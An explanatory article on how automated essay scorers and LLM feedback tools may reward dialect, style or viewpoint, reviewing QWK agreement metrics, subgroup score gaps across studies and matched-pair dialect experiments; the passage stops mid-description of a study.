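# Value transmission through automated essay scoring and AI feedback on student writing

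## How essay scorers and AI feedback tools work

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to score essays. Researchers first tried it in the 1960s, testing companies brought it to market in the late 1990s, and some state and national testing programmes now rely on it for part of their marking. In AI feedback, a newer practice, a large language model (LLM) comments on a student's draft, with or without a score. An LLM is a program trained on a vast body of text that can write, judge and comment on text when given instructions. Both practices appeal because human marking is slow and expensive.

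Scorers and feedback tools have preferences, in the sense that they give some kinds of writing higher scores or warmer comments than others. They should have some, since a scorer with no preference for good essays over bad ones would be useless. A preference becomes a problem when it attaches to something the test wasn't meant to measure, such as a dialect, a particular layout or the side of a question that the student takes. Students who want good marks may then write to suit the program, and may keep writing that way afterwards. Whether they do is an empirical question. Judging the evidence requires some knowledge of how the programs arrive at a score, because preferences can enter each design in a different way.

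### Weighted text features

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964, accepting from the start that a computer could not usually measure what a teacher looks for. He called a quality that matters to a human reader, such as apt word choice, a "trin", and a countable feature that tends to go with it, such as the share of uncommon words, a "prox". His program counted 30 proxes in each of 272 essays by high-school students. At least four teachers had judged every essay, and Page used multiple regression to find the weighted sum of proxes that best predicted their judgments. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, he reported a correlation of 0.71 between the program's predictions and the teachers' ratings. He also printed a table of correlations among five judges and, in its heading, invited readers to guess which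 one was the computer.

The list of proxes shows how a preference gets into such a system. Variation in word length correlated with higher ratings (0.53) and common words with lower ones (−0.48). Apostrophes also correlated with lower ratings (−0.23), presumably because they appear in contractions, and the regression gave them a small negative weight. Contractions such as "don't" therefore slightly lowered an essay's score, whatever it argued. Jack Hiller, one of Page's colleagues, compiled lists of words that signalled "opinionation" and vagueness, and found that these also correlated with lower ratings.

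The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, has scored essays with its own program, e-rater, since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features, including rates of grammatical error, average word length, and two measures of how closely the vocabulary resembles that of other essays on the topic. The program puts the features on a common scale, takes a weighted average, and rescales the result so that its mean and spread match those of a human rater's scores.

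To find grammar errors, the program checks how often pairs of neighbouring words and parts of speech occur in a large collection of edited text, and flags pairs that are much rarer than expected. The choice of collection therefore sets the standard, and a construction that is regular in some dialect but rare in edited print is liable to count as a mistake. The organisation feature measures how closely the essay follows a five-paragraph plan with an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion, so a fourth main point does not raise the organisation score.

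Two years earlier, Attali and Burstein had written in *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (2004) that this plan came from a teaching strategy for novice writers. In their models for grades six to eight, the feature based on it carried 26 to 35 percent of the total weight. In the 2006 version, the two measures of topic vocabulary together averaged 15 percent. Such scores depend mostly on form, a weakness that the writing teacher Les Perelman later exploited with computer-generated nonsense essays.

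Someone also chooses how much weight to give features such as organisation and grammar, even if they choose to calculate the weights with a regression. Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, compared versions of e-rater whose weights came from statistics with one whose weights came from two committees of writing experts.

### Models trained on human scores

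The next generation of scorers dropped the list of features. Developers take a neural network already trained on general patterns of language (Google's BERT is the best known), give it human-scored essays, and adjust its weights until its predictions come close to the human scores. The results are good on the field's own measure of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) cites QWK values of 0.78 to 0.80 for networks trained on ASAP 2.0, a public collection of essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, compared with 0.745 between human raters.

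A neural network can pick up preferences from the human scores it is trained on. If the raters marked down a turn of phrase, the network can learn to do the same, and nobody could find that preference by reading a list of weights. Page's regression was also fitted to teachers' ratings, so it could pick up their preferences too, but its thirty proxes limited what it could copy. In *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018) collected raters' written comments alongside their scores, used the comments to estimate each rater's bias, and proposed dropping the suspect essays from the training set.

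*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) makes a stronger claim, treating a QWK of 0.81 on one essay topic as a sign of "very high bias". This does not follow, because high agreement shows only that the program reproduces the human scores, whether those scores are fair or biased.

### Language models with a rubric

An LLM can score essays without any human-scored examples. The user writes a prompt that contains the rubric (the written criteria for scoring) and the essay, and asks for a score. Rangel and Davalos gave 22 LLMs the same prompt, which told the model to act as an expert rater and to use only the rubric supplied. They compared the results with human scores on ASAP 2.0 essays. The best of the 18 open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, reached a QWK of 0.604 on 1,000 essays. Two of the four commercial models did better, at 0.748 and 0.734, but on only 50 essays,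 so the margin of error is wide. An earlier synthesis of 65 studies, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found most agreement figures between 0.30 and 0.80.

A preference can now enter most obviously through the rubric and the prompt, where small changes visibly affect scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared models' scores for the same essays under the full rubric and under a short instruction that gave only the scale or the names of the traits. On ASAP 2.0, the full rubric raised Llama 3.1 70B's scores from 0.39 points below the human average to 0.05 below. On essays by learners of English, scored trait by trait, it lowered the same model's scores from 0.66 points below the human average to 0.83 below and reduced its agreement with the human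 raters. The models also often gave lower scores than human raters for grammar and conventions.

An LLM's scores also depend on habits of judgment it learned from its training text and from further tuning by its developers, based partly on people's opinions about which answers are better. A rubric does not remove these habits. In Rangel and Davalos's experiment, every model had the same rubric, but the models' average scores ranged from 0.49 points below the human average to 0.28 above it, and two models from one developer differed by about a third of a point.

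In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found that scores from models of the same family often agreed with one another, in several cases more closely than with human raters' scores. The models they tested, which ranged from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4, also tended to score short, thin essays generously and well-developed essays with small slips harshly. The agreement within families suggests that these scoring habits come from how a developer builds its models, but it does not show whether the training text or the tuning is responsible. Developers seldom publish either in full.

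### From scores to comments

Feedback conveys a preference much more directly than a score does, because it identifies what to change, while a score leaves the student to guess what earned it. This difference was already clear in Criterion, the web service through which ETS offered e-rater to schools. Criterion's comments came from the same analysis that supplied many of e-rater's features. It highlighted passive sentences, very long or very short sentences and repeated words, and it showed students which parts of an essay were present or missing. The five-paragraph plan affected the score through a weight that students never saw, but the comments came close to instructing them to follow it.

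Because LLMs write their comments freely, one cannot identify their preferences from a list of error types. Mathew and colleagues asked each model for a score and an explanation, then used a separate program to sort the remarks on each rubric trait into praise and criticism. Higher-scoring essays drew more praise and less criticism. This pattern was clear for content and organisation, but in one of the two essay collections they examined this way, it was irregular for word choice, sentence fluency and conventions, the traits where dialect and style would show most. A preference in a model's scores will therefore probably also appear in its comments, but the scores are a poor guide to its comments on a student's language.

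Comments are also harder to check than scores, which can be compared with a human grader's. Comments have no comparable reference, because two good teachers may suggest quite different revisions to the same draft.

### Which preferences are a problem

In test design, a test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. A feature of an essay is construct-irrelevant if it affects the score but isn't part of that ability. Spelling, for example, is part of the construct in a test of written conventions but not in an essay test of historical reasoning. Australia's National Assessment Program (NAP) has observed that much of the debate over automated scoring takes place without a clear definition of the construct. Without one, neither side can say what would count as a scoring error.

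Preferences of three sorts matter here:

- **Style.** A scorer gives more credit to a five-paragraph essay than to an equally good one that builds towards its thesis and states it last.
- **Dialect.** In African American English, a rule-governed dialect of English, "she be working late" means that she regularly works late. A scorer that counts the verb as an error takes marks off for following a different grammar.
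- **Viewpoint.** Two students answer the question whether the Electoral College works, one defending it and one attacking it, with equal skill, and one side scores higher.

A score or comment is value-neutral if it depends on dialect, identity or opinion only where the published rubric makes them criteria. The rubric still reflects values, since somebody decided that a clear thesis earns credit and a digression does not. Value neutrality in this sense means following a public standard, whether or not that standard is good.

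Dialect and viewpoint are fairly easy to classify under this definition, because rubrics that require standard written English state that requirement and hardly any rubrics award points for a political position. Style is harder, because rubrics describe it in loose terms such as "effective" or "well-organised", which a scoring program has to interpret in some specific way. A useful test for a style preference is whether it is part of the construct being measured.

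### What agreement with human raters can hide

Most evaluations of scorers report QWK. For a scale with K score levels the formula is

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the human gave score i and the machine score j. Eᵢⱼ is the number one would expect if the machine's scores were dealt out at random among the essays, with each rater's overall distribution kept as it was. The weight w grows with the square of the disagreement, so a three-point miss costs nine times as much as a one-point miss. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, show that the same quantity can be computed directly from the human scores h and machine scores m of n essays:

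κ = 1 − Σ(h − m)² / [Σh² + Σm² − 2(Σh)(Σm)/n]

The usual pass mark for quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 0.70, on the reasoning that about half of the variation in scores then comes from the scoring model and the rest is error. A second common check requires the average machine score to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes both as common practice. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* (2024) lists QWK among the metrics for the state's scoring engine.

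An invented example shows what can go unnoticed when programs score essays. Two programs score eight essays, four from students in group A and four from students in group B. Human raters have also scored the essays on a scale of 1 to 6.

| Essay | Group | Human score | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | A | 5 | 5 | 4 |
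| 5 | B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | B | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | B | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | B | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Average error, group A | | | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average error, group B | | | −1 | −0.5 |
| QWK | | | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Scorer X puts the essays within each group in the right order but takes one point off every essay from group B. Its squared errors add up to 4 and the denominator is 24, so its QWK is 1 − 4/24, or 0.83, well above the pass mark. Scorer Y makes the same number of one-point errors at the same score levels but spreads them over both groups. Its QWK is identical because the formula uses only pairs of scores, not information about who wrote the essays. Scorer Y shows only severity, a general tendency to score lower or higher than a reference, while Scorer X shows a one-point subgroup gap, a difference between groups in how far machine scores depart from human ones.

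Both scorers would fail the check on averages, since each is half a point low overall. But suppose Scorer X also added a point to every essay from group A. The overall averages would then match exactly and QWK would be 0.71, so Scorer X would pass both tests, even though two essays that human readers thought equal could get scores two points apart. The gap would show up only in separate calculations for each group.

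QWK has other limitations. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) points out that it is sensitive to how scores are distributed, and that its fixed penalty may not match what the levels of a rubric mean. QWK penalizes confusing a 3 with a 4 no more than confusing a 5 with a 6, even though the first error may decide whether a student passes. Rangel and Davalos add that a model that shifts every score by one point and a model that squeezes all scores towards the middle can reach a similar QWK, though subtracting a constant corrects only the shift.

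High agreement with human scores also does not establish that a program measures what the test is meant to measure. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to build a scorer based only on word count, and it reached a QWK of 0.688 on the remaining essays. None of the 18 open-weight LLMs did as well from the prompt alone. Attali and Burstein noted in 2006 that length alone can come close to human levels of agreement, and wrote that "clearly, such a system is not valid."

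The same finding complicates the case against the LLMs, whose scores followed length much less closely than human scores did (a correlation of 0.42 for the typical model, against 0.73). Longer essays may be better developed, or raters may give too much credit for length. If human scores are the only reference, a program that ignores an irrelevant feature that influences raters will appear to be wrong.

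### The three steps of value transmission

Value transmission requires three steps: a system rewards a preference, students adjust their writing to it, and the adjustment persists when the system is gone. Each step needs its own evidence, because a finding about one step is weak evidence about the next.

The cleanest way to show that a system rewards a preference is a matched-pair test, which scores two versions of one essay that differ in a single feature. If changing only "she be working" to "she is usually working" raises the score, the dialect feature caused the rise. The same design works for comments. A researcher submits one draft twice, changes only what the tool is told about the writer, and compares the advice. Comparing machine and human scores across groups provides weaker evidence because essays by different groups differ in many ways at once, and a program that faithfully copied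 biased raters would show no gap between machine and human scores.

To show that students adjust their writing to a program's preferences, researchers need samples from before and after the students see the scores or comments. They also need a comparison group that received something else, because students revise and improve anyway. The change must match the preference being studied. For example, longer essays after a term with a feedback tool are not evidence of a change in dialect. Students may also adjust because of their teachers, who may start to teach the five-paragraph plan once they know that it earns higher scores on the test. Testing researchers use the term "washback" for a test's influence on what is taught and learned before it. Washback can happen even if no student has used the program.

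Persistence is the hardest step to establish. Researchers need later writing by the same students, done without the tool and for a reader who does not favor the same features, and again a comparison group. A student who writes five paragraphs for the tool and something freer for a human reader has learned something useful about how the tool behaves, but has not adopted the values reflected in its scores.

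Experiments with writing assistants apply to essay scorers and feedback tools only by analogy, because writing assistants supply the wording themselves. A writer who accepts a suggested sentence changes the essay without having to learn anything from a score or a comment.

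## Machine and human scores compared across groups of students

A researcher can look for a subgroup gap by running a scoring program on a large collection of essays that humans have already scored, then comparing the two sets of scores for each group. ETS was well placed to try this early because it ran both the tests and a scoring program.

### e-rater and test takers from East Asia

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali found in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2014) that e-rater and human raters gave almost identical average scores to most groups taking the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. The exception was essays from mainland China, which e-rater scored much higher than people did. No such difference appeared for other Asian countries or for Taiwan, where Mandarin is also the main language. The Hechinger Report, a nonprofit education news outlet, describes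 a 2012 study of the TOEFL, ETS's test for non-native speakers of English, in which e-rater tended to inflate the scores of students from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as China.

The GRE result for Taiwan suggests that first language does not explain everything. Test preparation is a more plausible explanation. Some test takers may have memorised well-structured paragraphs that human readers easily recognised as off-topic but that had the kinds of features e-rater counts. In *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups*, Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014) suggested more general causes. Compared with human raters, e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors, gave too much credit for length, and occasionally gave too little for content.

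In a later ETS report, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) write that human raters appeared to follow conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. A human might, for instance, cap an essay that ignores the question at 2, however fluent it is. In a weighted sum, length and vocabulary can make up for the missing answer. A group that writes more essays of this kind will then get higher scores from the machine than from people, although no feature in the program refers to the group.

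These gaps did little harm to GRE candidates, because ETS used e-rater only as a check on the human score. If the two scores differed by more than a set amount, the essay went to another human reader.

### GPT-4o on 13,121 essays

In 2024 Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS made the same comparison for GPT-4o, then one of the newest models behind ChatGPT, and this time the machine's scores disadvantaged Asian students. The essays came from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of about 26,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. It suits such comparisons because it records the writers' race or ethnicity, gender and English-learner status, and for many of them also economic disadvantage and disability. ASAP 2.0 has similar records, and much of the later research uses one of these two collections.

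Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o the human raters' scoring guide, but no graded examples and no information about the students. According to The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8 on the six-point scale, while the human raters' scores averaged 3.7. Asian American students averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the human raters.

Most of that difference is severity. GPT-4o's scores averaged about 0.9 points below the human scores for white, Black and Hispanic students alike, and a school could correct this by adding 0.9 to every score. For Asian American students the difference was about 1.1 points, so they would still be about 0.2 points short after the correction. Only this remainder, which the article puts at a quarter of a point, is a subgroup gap.

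The remainder could arise because GPT-4o gave few high scores, without the model reacting to anything specific to Asian American writing. Human raters gave 732 essays the top score of 6, and GPT-4o gave it to three. The model also gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that humans had scored 5. If essays with a human score of 5 or 6 lost two points each and all others lost one, a group in which those high-scoring essays were 20 percentage points more common would lose an extra 0.2 points on average, even if the model treated equally good essays identically. Asian American students were the strongest writers in the collection, so a shortage of high scores would affect them most.

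A squeeze of the whole scale towards the middle is another possibility. The formula

machine score = 0.33 + 0.67 × human score

turns 3.7 into 2.8 and 4.3 into 3.2, which reproduces both of the published averages without any reference to race. But a straight line can be drawn through any two points, and this one makes a further prediction that fits less well. Groups with low human averages should lose less than others. On a different set of PERSUADE topics, white students averaged about half a point more than Black students, which would imply a difference in loss of 0.17 points. Johnson and Zhang found roughly the same loss for both groups. Either the squeeze was mainly at the top of the scale, or something else was also at work. They did not know the cause themselves.

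If a shortage of high scores caused the gap, the gap should shrink where high scores are rare and the model has better guidance. An experiment with ASAP 2.0 comes close to testing this. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to score about 5,200 essays that had never been public, and gave it a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that received that score. The model still bunched its scores at 3 and 4 and gave no 6s, but its average for each racial group was close to the human average, and for Asian and Pacific Islander students the difference was not statistically significant.

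According to the prompt, only 0.61 percent of the essays deserved a 6. In the ETS study the figure was 5.6 percent, so a model that never gave a 6 would take away far more points. The two experiments also used different prompts and essays, so the comparison supports the explanation but does not prove it.

### Students with the same human score

A more direct approach is to compare students from different groups whose essays received the same human score. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity*, did this with XLNet, a neural network they trained on human-scored PERSUADE essays. They tested it on 10,356 other essays, weighting them so that the groups had the same distribution of human scores. Agreement between XLNet and the human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.864, higher than the 0.745 between the collection's human raters.

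The remaining gaps were small. The network scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations lower than white students with the same human scores, and girls 0.06 higher than boys. It scored English learners and economically disadvantaged students 0.10 lower than their comparison groups, but these two differences were not statistically significant. Human raters had also scored Black students below white students and boys below girls, and Kwako and Ormerod concluded that the network slightly magnified existing differences.

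There is a less worrying explanation. Human scores contain chance error. Among students who all received a 4, those from a lower-scoring group are somewhat more likely to have been lucky, and those from a higher-scoring group to have been unlucky. A scorer that measured quality perfectly would therefore put the first group slightly lower, and would seem to magnify the difference between them. The expected size of this effect is

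(1 − reliability of the human scores) × difference between the group averages

PERSUADE's final scores draw on two raters who agree at about 0.75, which implies a reliability of about 0.85. With a difference of half a standard deviation between white and Black students, chance error in these scores alone would produce a gap of about 0.07 standard deviations, the same size as the gap Kwako and Ormerod found. This rough calculation does not rule out bias in XLNet, but a gap of that size is weak evidence for it.

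### English learners and three measures of fairness

Which scorer looks fairer can also depend on the measure used. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, studied 541 informative essays by third and fourth graders in one American school district, where 32 percent of the third graders and 46 percent of the fourth graders were English learners. They compared three LLMs with the current version of Project Essay Grade (PEG), which combines more than 800 features with deep learning. Trained raters had scored the essays on six traits, for a total score between 6 and 30. For the fairness comparison, each LLM received the rubric, a description of the age group and five scored examples.

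Besides calculating QWK separately for each group, Huang and Wilson used three measures. The first tests whether the squared difference between machine and human scores is larger for English learners. The second does the same with the absolute difference. The third measures how much knowing whether a student is an English learner improves predictions of the machine's error when the human score is already known. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

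| Scorer | QWK, other students | QWK, English learners | Extra squared error for English learners | Extra absolute error (points) | Added share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.80 | 0.69 | 6.29* | 0.69* | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.21 | 1.0%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.66 | −0.24 | 0.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.50 | −0.35 | 1.6%* |

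PEG has a problem with English learners on the first two measures and the LLMs do not, but the reverse is true on the last measure. Huang and Wilson take this to mean that the LLMs reduced the obvious disparities but kept subtler ones. That may be right, but PEG's 0.6 percent and Gemini's 0.9 percent are nearly equal, even though they fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold, and even Claude's 1.6 percent is small. PEG's larger errors are the firmer finding, though an extra 0.69 points is modest on a scale that runs from 6 to 30.

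All four scorers had a lower QWK for English learners, even though GPT-4o's absolute errors were, if anything, slightly smaller for them. This can happen because QWK measures errors relative to the spread of the scores. If English learners' scores lie closer together, errors of the same size produce a lower QWK. A difference in QWK between groups is therefore poor evidence of bias unless the groups' scores have a similar spread.

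### Eleven first languages

The category "English learner" covers children who may have little in common except that they are learning English. The TOEFL11 collection allows a finer comparison, with 1,100 essays from each of 11 first-language groups. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, scored all 12,100 with Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight LLM that he had adapted using 480 human-scored essays on two other topics. TOEFL11 includes only each essay's band (low, medium or high), not its original human score. The model scored in half points, so Gayed could check whether its scores differed between language groups within the same band.

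The model gave higher scores to essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.21 points among low-band essays, 0.33 among medium-band ones and 0.30 among high-band ones. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the low band, the model moved 52 percent of the European group's into a higher band, but only 34 percent of the East Asian group's.

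Gayed could largely rule out the mix of writers' languages in the 480 training essays as the cause of the score differences between language groups. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of these essays (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers 0.34 standard deviations below the average for their band and Spanish speakers 0.11 above it. Chinese speakers had written the most, 83, and scored 0.23 below.

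Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may respond to features linked to a writer's first language that the rubric does not count, such as a way of organising an essay or a characteristic type of error. Or the European writers may have been better than others in the same band, since a single band can include both a 4.0 and a 5.0.

His own tables give some evidence for choosing between them. If the bands hide real differences, the languages with the most essays in the high band should also have the highest model scores within bands. Across the 11 languages the correlation between the two is 0.94, which is strong evidence of real differences in quality. Those differences do not explain every gap, though. Italian and Korean speakers had almost the same share of low-band essays (15 percent each) and not very different shares in the high band (28 and 23 percent), but the model scored Korean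 speakers a third of a standard deviation lower. French and Spanish speakers had nearly identical distributions, but the model scored French speakers 0.21 higher. Some bias toward particular first languages may well remain, though it is probably smaller than the headline gaps. The original half-point scores would settle most of the question.

### Whether a scorer recognises the writer

None of these programs was given the writer's identity, so any group-related preference had to come from the text. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025), a study at Monash University in Australia, tested whether a model can work out a student's background from the writing and whether its scoring changes when it can. For each of 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics, the researchers asked GPT-4o, in separate sessions,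 to guess the writer's gender, to guess whether the writer was a native English speaker, and to score the essay.

GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only 8 percent of the essays, and its scores showed little gender bias. It guessed the language background of nearly every writer and was right 82 percent of the time on average. Since 90 percent of the writers were native speakers, always answering "native" would have been right more often. GPT-4o did better than that only on the topic of distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. It was right 86 percent of the time on those essays, compared with 75 percent for always answering "native".

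When GPT-4o had guessed a writer's language background correctly, its average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native than for native writers. When it had guessed wrongly or declined to guess, the error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. The scoring session contained no trace of the guess, and features of the essays may explain the pattern. Essays with many signs of a second language are easier to identify, and the same signs may affect the score directly, in some cases because they count under the rubric. The native writers whom GPT-4o misidentified presumably had such signs in their essays too, which would narrow the gap in the group of wrong guesses. The results therefore do not establish that the model recognises non-native writers and then treats them differently.

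The evidence also comes mostly from one topic, distance learning, which was the subject of two-thirds of the 561 non-native essays. Some other topics had about 30 essays each. The pattern held for distance learning but reversed for compulsory extracurricular activities.

Kwako and Ormerod tested what information their trained XLNet carried by replacing its last layer and training only the new layer to predict a student's group instead of a score. The predictions were poor for nearly every group and topic. The one clear success was English-learner status in essays about distance learning, with a kappa of 0.75. Two different models thus identified language background well on the same topic and not convincingly elsewhere, which suggests something unusual about those essays or how they were collected. Kwako and Ormerod also point out that finding such information in a network does not show that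 the network uses it to score.

Race seems harder to infer. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) trained a small neural network to predict students' race or ethnicity from their PERSUADE essays. It was right for 52.5 percent of new essays, while always answering "white" would have been right for about 44 percent.

### Why the results conflict

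Some comparisons find hardly any bias. In *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide*, Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025) had eight open and closed LLMs score essays from the First Certificate in English, a Cambridge exam for learners, with three scored examples in each prompt. The models' errors were similar for Asian and non-Asian writers and for writers above and below about 25, except in two of the five types of writing, commentaries and suggestions, where the differences reached 5 percent. Yang and colleagues also cite Yancey, LaFlair and colleagues (2023), who had GPT-4 rate short essays by English learners and found no significant difference in bias by gender or first language.

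Part of the conflict comes from how researchers group students. Gayed's model scored Hindi speakers 0.29 standard deviations above the average for their band and Korean speakers 0.34 below it. In a study with a single "Asian" category, these differences would almost cancel out. In the GRE research, an average over all Asian countries would likewise have hidden much of the gap for mainland China.

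The prompt and any examples also affect how severely a model scores. GPT-4o was nearly a point too severe without examples in the ETS study, but close to the human average on ASAP 2.0 when given examples and percentages. *Differences between human and AI scoring*, a meta-analysis of English-language assessments, found that systems built for scoring differed little from human raters on average, while LLMs differed by more than a standard deviation, and that results varied widely between studies. When a model is very severe or uses only part of the scale, groups with different average human scores can easily lose different numbers of points relative to those scores.

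Finally, scoring programs differ in which groups they favour. e-rater favoured some East Asian test takers, while GPT-4o marked Asian American students down. The Hechinger Report notes that a scorer based on BERT, built for a coding competition in 2021, gave Asian American students higher marks than humans did for answers on a reading test. These were different students doing different tasks, and "Asian" covers both American teenagers and adults applying to universities from abroad. Each result applies to one program, with one prompt, on one kind of essay, so there is no reason to expect a single answer to whether machines are biased against a group.

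### The limits of human scores as a reference

All of these studies measure how much machine scores differ from human scores, which does not show which of the two is wrong. Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that their network may be fairer than the human raters even though it widens the gaps. Checking this would require items known to be free of bias as a reference for both sets of scores, and they knew of no public collection that had them. The raters for ASAP 2.0 were trained to avoid bias and still gave Black students lower average scores than Asian and Pacific Islander students. Burleigh and colleagues note that this may reflect unequal schooling rather than unfair marking, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

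In the part of PERSUADE that Badola and colleagues used for training, Asian students' essays averaged 463 words, white students' 436 and Black students' 366. An LLM that gives less credit for length than human raters do, as most of those in Rangel and Davalos's experiment did, will lower the scores of the group that writes most, relative to human scores. GPT-4o's extra deduction for Asian American students may therefore have been partly a correction, if human raters overvalue length, or simply a mistake, if they don't, and the gap between machine and human scores would be the same in both cases.

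PERSUADE records students' race but not their dialect, and many Black students write school essays with no trace of African American English. A lower machine score for Black students could come from dialect, length, choice of examples, spelling or the quality of the argument, some of which the score is meant to measure. Matching students by human score narrows the possibilities only as far as the human scores can be trusted. Separating these causes requires a matched-pair test.

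## Experiments that change dialect or style and keep the content

The matched-pair test adapts the matched-guise method from linguistics. Linguists record one speaker giving the same message in two dialects or languages, play the recordings to listeners who think they are hearing two people, and ask what each person is like. Since the speaker and the message stay the same, any difference in the judgments must come from the language variety. In the essay test, a scorer replaces the listeners and receives the two versions of each essay separately, under the same instructions. The average difference in score over many pairs estimates how much the altered feature raises or lowers the score.

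### Building a fair pair

It is hard to change a text's dialect without changing its content. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues took students' written answers to maths questions and replaced one feature of African American English in each with a standard form. One student had written that "no one can't pay no more than 12$". In African American English, as in many other dialects, several negatives can express a single negation, so the student presumably meant that nobody could pay more than $12. The standard version became "any one can pay more than 12$", which means the opposite. If a scorer treated the two answers differently, the reason might be the change in meaning and not the dialect.

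The method of changing the dialect also affects the results. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites an experiment that converted reasoning questions into African American English in two ways, by inserting dialect features according to rules and by having people rewrite the questions. The inserted features lowered the models' performance considerably less than the human rewrites did. Rule-based tests may therefore understate the effect of dialect as people write it. A human rewrite is more realistic, but it changes several things at once, so it can't show which change affected the score.

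Scores can also differ by chance, because an LLM may give the same essay different scores on two occasions. A careful test scores the unchanged essay twice and uses the difference as a baseline. This matters most for weak essays, because any group picked for low first scores includes some that were unlucky, and these tend to score higher the second time even if unchanged. If the unchanged essays rise by 3 points on average and the altered versions by only 1, the alteration lowered scores by 2 points on average, even though the altered versions scored higher than the originals first did.

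### Informal and non-native phrasing

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 good answers, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essay writing. They made three altered versions of each answer: one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language, and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal maths answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded the originals and the 180 altered answers from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to judge only content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, style, informal language or non-standard English.

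Both models penalised the altered essays anyway. The table gives the average number of points lost.

| Model | Informal language | Non-native phrasing | Grammar and spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.90 | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Llama's penalty for informal language also varied little from essay to essay. The average and effect size that Jadhav and colleagues report imply that at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points, which looks more like a fixed deduction than an occasional misreading.

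In mathematics and programming the penalties almost disappeared. Only one of the 12 combinations of model, subject and alteration had a statistically significant effect, a 0.40-point deduction by Qwen for non-native phrasing in maths. This is plausible, since a correct equation stays correct in slang. But the essay penalties may not all be bias, because wording is part of an essay's quality and a casual rewrite can make an argument less precise. The researchers wrote all the answers and set the reference grades themselves, so there was no independent check that the two versions of an essay were equally well argued. They also graded every original at least 7 out of 10, so the results don't show whether slang would lower the grade of a half-right maths answer.

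The experiment by Jadhav and colleagues shows that the penalty for informal style persisted under one set of instructions. This is narrower than their conclusion that prompting can't fully override the models' association between informal style and poor quality. They didn't grade any essays the same way without those instructions, so we can't tell whether the instructions reduced the penalty. A school that adds a line such as "ignore style" to its prompt still has no grounds for assuming that the line works.

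Results from real student essays are less clear-cut. *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) used 5,875 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10. A program created altered versions of each essay by misspelling words, replacing English nouns with Spanish ones ("Tierra" for "Earth"), inserting Spanish words that resemble their English equivalents ("océano" for "ocean"), or mixing the two languages within a phrase ("en la Earth"). Each type of alteration was applied to 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the eligible words. GPT-4o then scored the essays from 0 to 100 and was instructed to grade content and ignore language errors.

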